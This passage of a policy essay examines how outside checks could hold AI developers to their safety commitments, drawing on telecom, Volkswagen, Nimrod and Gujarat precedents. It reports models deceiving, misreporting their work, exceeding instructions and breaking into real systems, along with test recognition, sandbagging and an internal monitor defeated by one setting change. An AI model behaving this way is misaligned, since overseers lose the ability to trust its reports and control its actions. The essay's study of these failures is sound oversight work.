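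The same calculation can support the opposite remedy, which is to keep the condition but have it judged by someone who does not lose money by finding a danger. The Bell companies had an enormous incentive to declare their markets open, and regulators responded by keeping the checklist and adding outside testers and state investigations. But an independent judge would not have solved the problem of competition, because Anthropic would still have fallen behind if it had paused on the judge's orders while its rivals kept going.

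Critics thought that Anthropic had broken its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky now prefers aspirational goals to specific promises. A commenter on Karnofsky's post about the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled asking Anthropic employees what the company had promised. Almost all had pointed to the policy as an explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold Anthropic accountable. The commenter also noted that Karnofsky had once written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

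This is the critics' best point, because competition was already fierce in 2023 and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts. Gallagher cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly and explained why, and the old version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them. None of the critics quoted here shows that Anthropic released a model in breach of the version then in force.

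Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and then sets out a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work. Its most detailed part covers when Anthropic writes risk reports, what they contain, what it may leave out of the public version, and how it chooses and briefs outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic said the new structure would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared and whether reviewers saw it. But Anthropic can meet the reporting requirement however bad the findings are, whereas the old policy treated some findings as a reason to stop.

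Anthropic endorsed California's law while it was still a bill, and just before the law took effect it published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the scaling policy, because it sets out levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In Gallagher's view, the law enforces only the framework's promises, which are too vague to break, and not the more detailed ones in the scaling policy.

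OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now similarly covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework remains its own approach and can go beyond what the law requires. There is an innocent reason to separate the two. If every ambitious promise becomes enforceable, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less, so it keeps the ambitious version in a second document. But a company can then comply fully with its legal document while breaking the promises that made its reputation.

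### The model OpenAI held back

In one recent case, a developer's own standard did stop a release. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

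In *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than before on two important tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it sometimes carried on without the user's permission, trying to use outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe.

This is evidence that a developer's own conditions can bind it, because OpenAI had a finished model and a launch date, and no regulator had told it to stop. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's post of 18 November, also describes alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, the kind of protection at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

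But several things made this an easier promise to keep than a pause. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a danger, so OpenAI's customers would have objected too. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few months earlier. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. The wait was also short, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the successor it released instead, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1.

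The decision also does not show that OpenAI followed a published threshold. The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for deception, and Jain referred to a "bar" without giving the score it required. Outsiders know that the model failed but can't tell how badly, or whether an earlier model with a similar score had passed.

It is also impossible to tell from these cases how often developers comply. Campaigners publicise apparent breaches, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. There is no public record of models that companies quietly drop or repair, or of breaches that nobody notices.

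### Which disputes had a telephone counterpart?

Three of the four disputes resemble arguments that telephone regulators had to settle.

| Type of dispute | AI case | Closest telephone case | Who decided the telephone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards | Qwest argued that the law did not say clearly which agreements it had to file | The Minnesota commission, then two federal courts |
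| Scope | Google's use of earlier evaluations for Deep Think | Bell Atlantic's record on voice lines stood in for its record on DSL | The FCC, then a federal court |
| Metric | xAI's release of a model above its limit | Bell Atlantic finished about 90% of hot cuts on time, against a state target of 95% | The FCC, then a federal court |
| Rewriting | Anthropic's removal of the pause | None at the level of the checklist | — |

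The telephone companies won some of these arguments, so an outside decision-maker did not guarantee a strict result. The FCC accepted a hot-cut figure below the state's target, much as xAI released a model that scored above the company's own limit. But the FCC had heard from Bell Atlantic's opponents, published its reasons and then had to defend them in court. A judge had to answer AT&T's argument that the unexplained hot-cut failures should count against Bell Atlantic, whereas xAI's critics could only write about the breach after the release.

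The FCC accepted weak evidence about DSL in New York, but it told later applicants what evidence it would expect from them, so the New York evidence did not automatically become the standard. No outside body tells Google what evidence a future Deep Think update will need.

The telephone regime largely prevented companies from gaming their conditions by rewriting them. SBC got one timing rule changed to match its own reading, but the state commission had to approve the change. The companies could not change the checklist itself, because Congress had written it and had forbidden even the FCC to shorten it. Bell companies that disliked it had to campaign for a softer standard, whereas Anthropic could soften its policy without persuading anyone outside the company.

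## Can tests and written safety arguments prove that an AI model is safe to release?

Even if a company could not rewrite its conditions, it would still have to prove that it had met them. Before releasing a model, an AI developer may need to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that the safeguards work, or that the model will behave in use as it did in tests, and each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

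| Claim | Evidence that suits it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the dangerous thing | Tests in which skilled people try hard to make it succeed | The testers did not try hard enough |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Attacks on the safeguards, and records that they stayed switched on | Real attackers are more patient, or a filter fails unnoticed |
| The model will behave in use as it did in tests | A comparison of its behaviour in tests and in real use | The model recognises tests, or misbehaves too rarely for a test to show it |

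If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, failures in its filters matter much less. Developers that find no dangerous capability can therefore release a model with the least work on safeguards, and Karnofsky has described the pressure this put on Anthropic's staff. The claim that a model has no dangerous capability is also the hardest of the three to prove.

### What a low score proves

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. They may rewrite the instructions, connect the model to other software, let it work for longer, train it on similar tasks or, as OpenAI does, use a version that hardly ever refuses.

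The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, and then only has to recognise which attempt worked.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured how much further AI models get in a cyberattack when their token limit is raised. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models attacked a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. Raising the limit to 100 million improved models' results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running them. The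 best single attempt completed 22 steps.

A developer that reported only the average of 9.8 would have given readers a poor idea of the danger, even though the figure was accurate. The researchers also saw no sign that the gains were levelling off, so the limit of what the models could do was still unknown even with the larger budget. A low score is much more convincing if the developer publishes the time, tools and attempts it allowed, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

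The model could also underperform on purpose. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the institute's research, reports that models could sometimes do this when testers told them to. As of December 2025, the institute had no evidence of models doing it unprompted.

A developer can most easily defend the claim that a model can't do a dangerous task when the model fails at something much simpler. A model that cannot follow a basic laboratory procedure is unlikely to manage a whole weapons project, however well someone instructs it. Developers lose this argument as models master the simpler tasks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of the document, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models score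 too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Saturated tests reveal little about what a model still can't do, and Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low" with less conviction than before.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Safeguards are easier to test, because testers can attack them and measure how much effort it takes to get through. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safety rules), up from minutes for an earlier generation of models. That was roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

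Results like these support a claim such as "skilled testers needed several hours", which is narrower and more useful than "the model is protected". A regulator can compare that time with the effort it expects from a real attacker, but it can't assume that someone who wants a weapon will give up after a few hours.

The safeguards also have to keep working. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its automated misuse filters. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. No test before release can establish that a filter will still work months later. Checking that it still works takes continuous records, much like the monthly figures that telephone regulators collected after approval.

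### Volkswagen and the test that the car could detect

A test predicts how a product will behave in use only if the product behaves the same way during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. American law calls such software a defeat device and bans it.

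The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The team's results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat's were 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment or the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

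Road measurements revealed a gap between how Volkswagen's diesel cars performed in tests and in use, but the company spent more than a year offering technical explanations and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel cars until it could explain the results. KPMG had guarded against a similar gap in New York by comparing the service its mock telephone company received with what real carriers were getting.

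AI models can sometimes recognise tests too. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

The models in that experiment were told to look for tests. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, report how often models mention being tested without being prompted. In Anthropic's automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, the model said in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of these tests, although Anthropic still considered it better behaved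 than its predecessors. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that the outside tester Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in a preliminary look. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so 13% is probably an underestimate. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. The experiment with suppressed activity is stronger evidence because it tested how changing the recognition affected behaviour.

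Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, so there was code to find, there were people who had ordered it, and the company could confess. An AI model may treat tests differently even though its developer never intended it to. During training, the developer rewards good behaviour in situations it has set up. If those situations share recognisable features, the model may learn to behave well when it encounters them. Nobody will have designed the difference or be able to point to it in the code, so the company's staff could sincerely vouch for the model.

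A penalty for lying does nothing about this, just as the FCC's rule against deliberate misrepresentation did not cover SBC's careless affidavits. A better rule would make the developer measure the gap between the model's behavior in tests and in use, and hold the developer responsible for that gap whatever the cause. It would also catch a company that had deliberately trained its model to pass a particular assessor's tests.

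Measuring that gap is harder for a model than for a car. The Volkswagens polluted on almost every ordinary journey, so testing a handful of cars was enough to expose them. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would find nothing nine times out of ten, yet at a million tasks a day, the model would cause about ten such incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much searching it can take to find rare events. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts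 to give to METR, the company discovered relevant records that the scan had missed, including those of the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The last search is fairly good evidence, though Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged. The earlier search shows that a clean result may only mean the search was too narrow. The incidents also complicate the usual worry about tests, because the models had been told that real systems were part of a simulation and may have done damage they would have avoided if they had known the truth. A model in ordinary use could also mistake real systems for a simulation, even if nobody told it they were one.

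The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation are the nearest equivalents of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. But the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

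### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

A regulator using a checklist decides in advance what a company must do, whereas a safety case is the company's own argument that its system is safe. The company divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives reasoning and evidence for each. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

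Safety cases suit AI because nobody yet knows what a complete checklist would contain. A reviewer who finds a gap in a safety case can reject the argument, whereas the FCC could not add an item to the telephone checklist. But the company chooses which argument to make and writes the document to persuade, so the reviewer has to notice what the company left out, which is much harder than checking what it included.

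On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

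He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the ministry still accepted the work as finished. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, did not stop it. Britain had adopted safety cases partly to get away from this kind of box-ticking.

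Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would try to manage risk instead of assuming safety. He recommended that they be succinct, easy to understand, accessible to the people who need them, and proportionate to the danger, with as little supporting paperwork as possible. He also said they should be "home-grown", written by people who know and operate the system rather than by outside consultants. He wanted a strong, independent regulator for military aircraft, which the ministry set up in 2010.

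These remedies conflict a little. The people who know a system best are often the most likely to already believe it is safe, so having them write the safety argument is a good rule only if someone independent reads it. A short document is easier to challenge, but it can leave out the detail that a challenger needs.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

In October 2025 Anthropic published an early version of such an argument for its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for this kind of danger from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. In plain words, they are:

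1. the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed;
2. the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm;
3. severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
4. unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations should do little harm;
5. if known misalignment, or the kind limited to certain situations, did lead towards a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably prevent it;
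6. it would be somewhat likely to prevent one even if the misalignment ran through everything;
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways that harm could happen;
8. there is little risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model.

This is a real argument with parts that a critic can attack, and it includes a section on its limitations. At 186 pages, it would fail Haddon-Cave's test of brevity. He would also have worried that Anthropic supports the third claim partly by citing its experience with earlier models, which resembles citing the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying. Anthropic also relies on experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and an assessment of their alignment.

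Several safety claims together are stronger than any one of them only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a single hidden fault defeats all three, the risk is at least 5%. Test recognition could be such a fault, because a model that knows it is being tested might conceal both what it can do and how it would behave. Anthropic lists the possibility that test recognition is more common than it believes as a limitation of its report.

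METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models themselves.

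METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. It depends mostly on claims about what the models can't yet do. Poor elicitation can make such claims look true, and each new model weakens them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of the company's private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was also low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

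Anthropic has responded publicly to a separate METR report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, said that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with that report. White accepted that Anthropic's redactions made the report hard for others to verify, but did not address the criticism of the misalignment argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced closer access for METR, was not a reply to the October review, because it came out five days earlier.

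In an earlier exchange, in May, METR (2026) published its finding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. No reader of the Nimrod's safety case pressed for that kind of correction.

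The timing of a safety argument also matters. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Anthropic considers misaligned models more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A model may already be writing code and running experiments there before anyone decides whether to release it.

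## Who should check compliance, and who should choose and pay the checker?

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had let it read the internal version. But a company can decline to invite an assessor back, so an assessor that wants more work or better access has a reason to soften its criticism. Many industries have this problem because firms usually hire and pay the people who check them. The best experimental evidence on a different arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

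### Auditors that the polluters hired

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, though on paper the auditors were tightly controlled. The regulator had to recertify each team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

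For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test this system. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average plant paid about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

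To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

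### What changed when plants could no longer choose

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work;
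- engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

False passes fell by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on more honest firms joining the new system.

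Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

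The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator would act on the result.

Because the researchers tested the four parts as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed, but it does offer weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay made auditors more truthful. Under the old system, auditors seem to have become more accurate after engineers repeated their readings at one plant. The trial offers no separate evidence on the other two parts, random assignment and central payment.

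Duflo and her colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee but not subject to repeat measurements could take the money and still invent the readings. An auditor subject to repeat measurements but still hired by the plants would want a reputation for leniency. This argument is convincing, but it is reasoning rather than an experimental result.

American telephone regulators had already tried choosing the checker themselves and having the company pay. New York hired KPMG at Bell Atlantic's expense, but in Michigan SBC chose its own second auditor.

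### How much do AI assessors get to see?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described outside assessment of AI as it stood in December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as an ordinary customer. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days, and a company might change the model while they were testing it. Companies negotiated the terms of each assessment in private, and sometimes did not name the assessor.

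The largest gap between AI and older industries was in the use of non-public information. A financial auditor reads a company's books, but AI assessors rarely or never saw training data, a model's internal workings, or even basic records of its training and deployment. Brundage and colleagues concluded that full frontier AI auditing, which uses deep access to check a company's claims and practices, did not yet exist. Several of them work for organisations that would gain business from their proposals, although their criticisms also apply to those organisations' own work.

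They propose four levels of assurance, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
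| 2, moderate | Months with key systems, internal records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years of access to all models, records and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

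They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They did not think anyone could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Even at level 2, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it, so the audit might catch carelessness like that behind SBC's false affidavits but would probably miss secret deals like Qwest's.

The levels don't measure how safe a company is, because an auditor could be highly confident that the company's safeguards are poor. The estimated costs don't look prohibitive compared with what SBC spent each year running its performance plans.

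An accurate audit can also give a wrong picture of a company if it covers only part of it. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor that finds the main public product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier internal model with wider permissions. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### Four kinds of checker

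The table compares four ways of organising compliance checks. The last column is partly conjecture, because none of these arrangements has a long track record in AI.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Cost | Likeliest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reviewer | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Probably close to assurance level 1 or 2 | Write vaguer promises |
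| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents | At risk from daily contact and from the company's control of access | Staff time on both sides, heavier for the assessor | Steer the assessor towards well-run areas |
| Government evaluator | Mostly by agreement with the company | No company fees, but open to political pressure | Public money | Offer access late, or to a limited version |
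| Licensed private verifier | Whatever the licence or law requires | Depends on who assigns and pays | Rises with the assurance level | Shop for a lenient verifier |

Homewood and colleagues argue for the narrowest of these, the compliance review, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Reviewers check whether a company is following its own safety framework and leave the question of whether the framework is good enough to an adequacy review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

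A compliance reviewer at xAI could have caught before release that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the company's dishonesty limit, but would have had no reason to object that the limit was a poor test of control. A reviewer also needs the power to interpret unclear rules. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its own framework, and a reviewer who accepted that interpretation would have found nothing wrong.

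An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the systems misidentify an agent's activity, which made them much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Tests of the public product would hardly have revealed the flaw, so this is good evidence for having assessors work inside the company.

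The other attempt shows how much an investigation depends on its terms. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

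The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The company should explain any refusal of access, and the assessor should say whether the company's redactions affect the conclusions.

One of the suggestions for reassuring developers, an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before the assessor publishes its findings, would undermine the rest. Companies could withdraw whenever they expected bad findings, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it was. If a contract has such a clause, the assessor should at least be free to announce that the company has withdrawn.

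Government evaluators do not need developers' fees. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Their own figures weaken this argument, since the British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with perhaps 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Their worry about concentrating too much power over AI in one institution is harder to answer. A government may also want to use the models it is supposed to judge.

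Under one proposal, private auditors would do most of the checking, with public supervision. An accreditation programme would license the auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" would inspect their work and could revoke their licences. This arrangement is modelled on the board that has overseen the accountants of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards.

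Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on licences alone. Its auditors were certified, faced a limit on repeat business and could lose their right to work, but they still passed plants that broke the law. The same audit firms became far more truthful when the plants no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated their measurements.

AI verifiers may depend even more on their clients. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A verifier whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and list remedies, such as an industry levy, payment by insurers or a fund run by a regulator, but they recommend research instead of choosing one. The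 Gujarat trial justifies at least trying a central fund.

The rest of the Gujarat system would need adjusting for AI. AI assessors specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, so a public body would have to match them to the work instead of assigning them at random. It would also have to repeat a larger share of their tests. If an auditor invents readings on ten visits, and each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, there is an 89% chance that someone will repeat at least one. For an AI assessor who makes only three assessments a year and invents results in all of them, the chance falls to 49%. The public body would have to repeat half of all assessments to raise it to about 88%.

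The most promising arrangement is probably for a public body to assign licensed verifiers to work inside the company and to pay them from a levy. Government evaluators would also repeat some of the verifiers' tests. Each part has a precedent, but nobody has tried the whole arrangement in AI.

### People who carry bad news

An embedded assessor learns a lot from the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues count it as a risk for developers that employees may tell an assessor about concerns they have not raised with management. For everyone outside the company, such disclosures are one of the main reasons to embed an assessor, but they depend on employees knowing what they are allowed to say.

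A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 made that question urgent. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

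Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals might discourage colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety.

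These accounts do not settle who is right. OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work.

Whatever happened, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less. Minnesota's regulators lost evidence without knowing it when Qwest's rivals agreed to stay out of its case. Nothing in the two accounts shows that OpenAI told anyone to keep quiet, but uncertainty can also deprive an assessor of evidence. A company and its assessor could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. The company could also promise to tell the assessor if it disciplines anyone interviewed, so that the assessor could ask why.

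Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor may soften its conclusions because it needs the company's cooperation to see the next model. Paying assessors from a central fund would protect their income but not their access, so their right to examine later models has to come from a law or from a contract that the company cannot simply end.

### Too few assessors, too many secrets, weak standards

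Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialist organisations that assess frontier AI for safety. They think the field could soon cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to judge. Embedded work may worsen the shortage by taking people away from testing models before release. Demand will also rise, because six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

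This is a good reason to start with the most capable developers, but not to leave the checking to the companies. Steady demand would give people a reason to train as assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, a lead auditor without shares in the company could hire specialists for narrow tasks, including recent employees of AI companies, as long as it disclosed their interests. The greater danger is that a deadline arrives before there are enough assessors. Companies would then have to hire someone, and a firm that knew little about AI could sell them a quick certificate, much as Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements.

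Secrecy is a more serious objection, because an assessor who can see a model's weights or security systems could leak them or have them stolen. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than testing remotely, since the company can supply the computers, supervise the rooms and check what leaves the building. But an assessor on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Banks and nuclear plants accept inspectors despite similar risks. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. A similar rule could stop an AI assessor from taking one developer's secrets to another.

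These precautions address most of the arguments for refusing access, but they do not determine what the public may read. Even a justified redaction can give readers too favourable an impression, as METR found with Anthropic's risk report.

Publication also carries a legal risk. After Capital One suffered a data breach, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one, which is a reason to require them of every leading developer.

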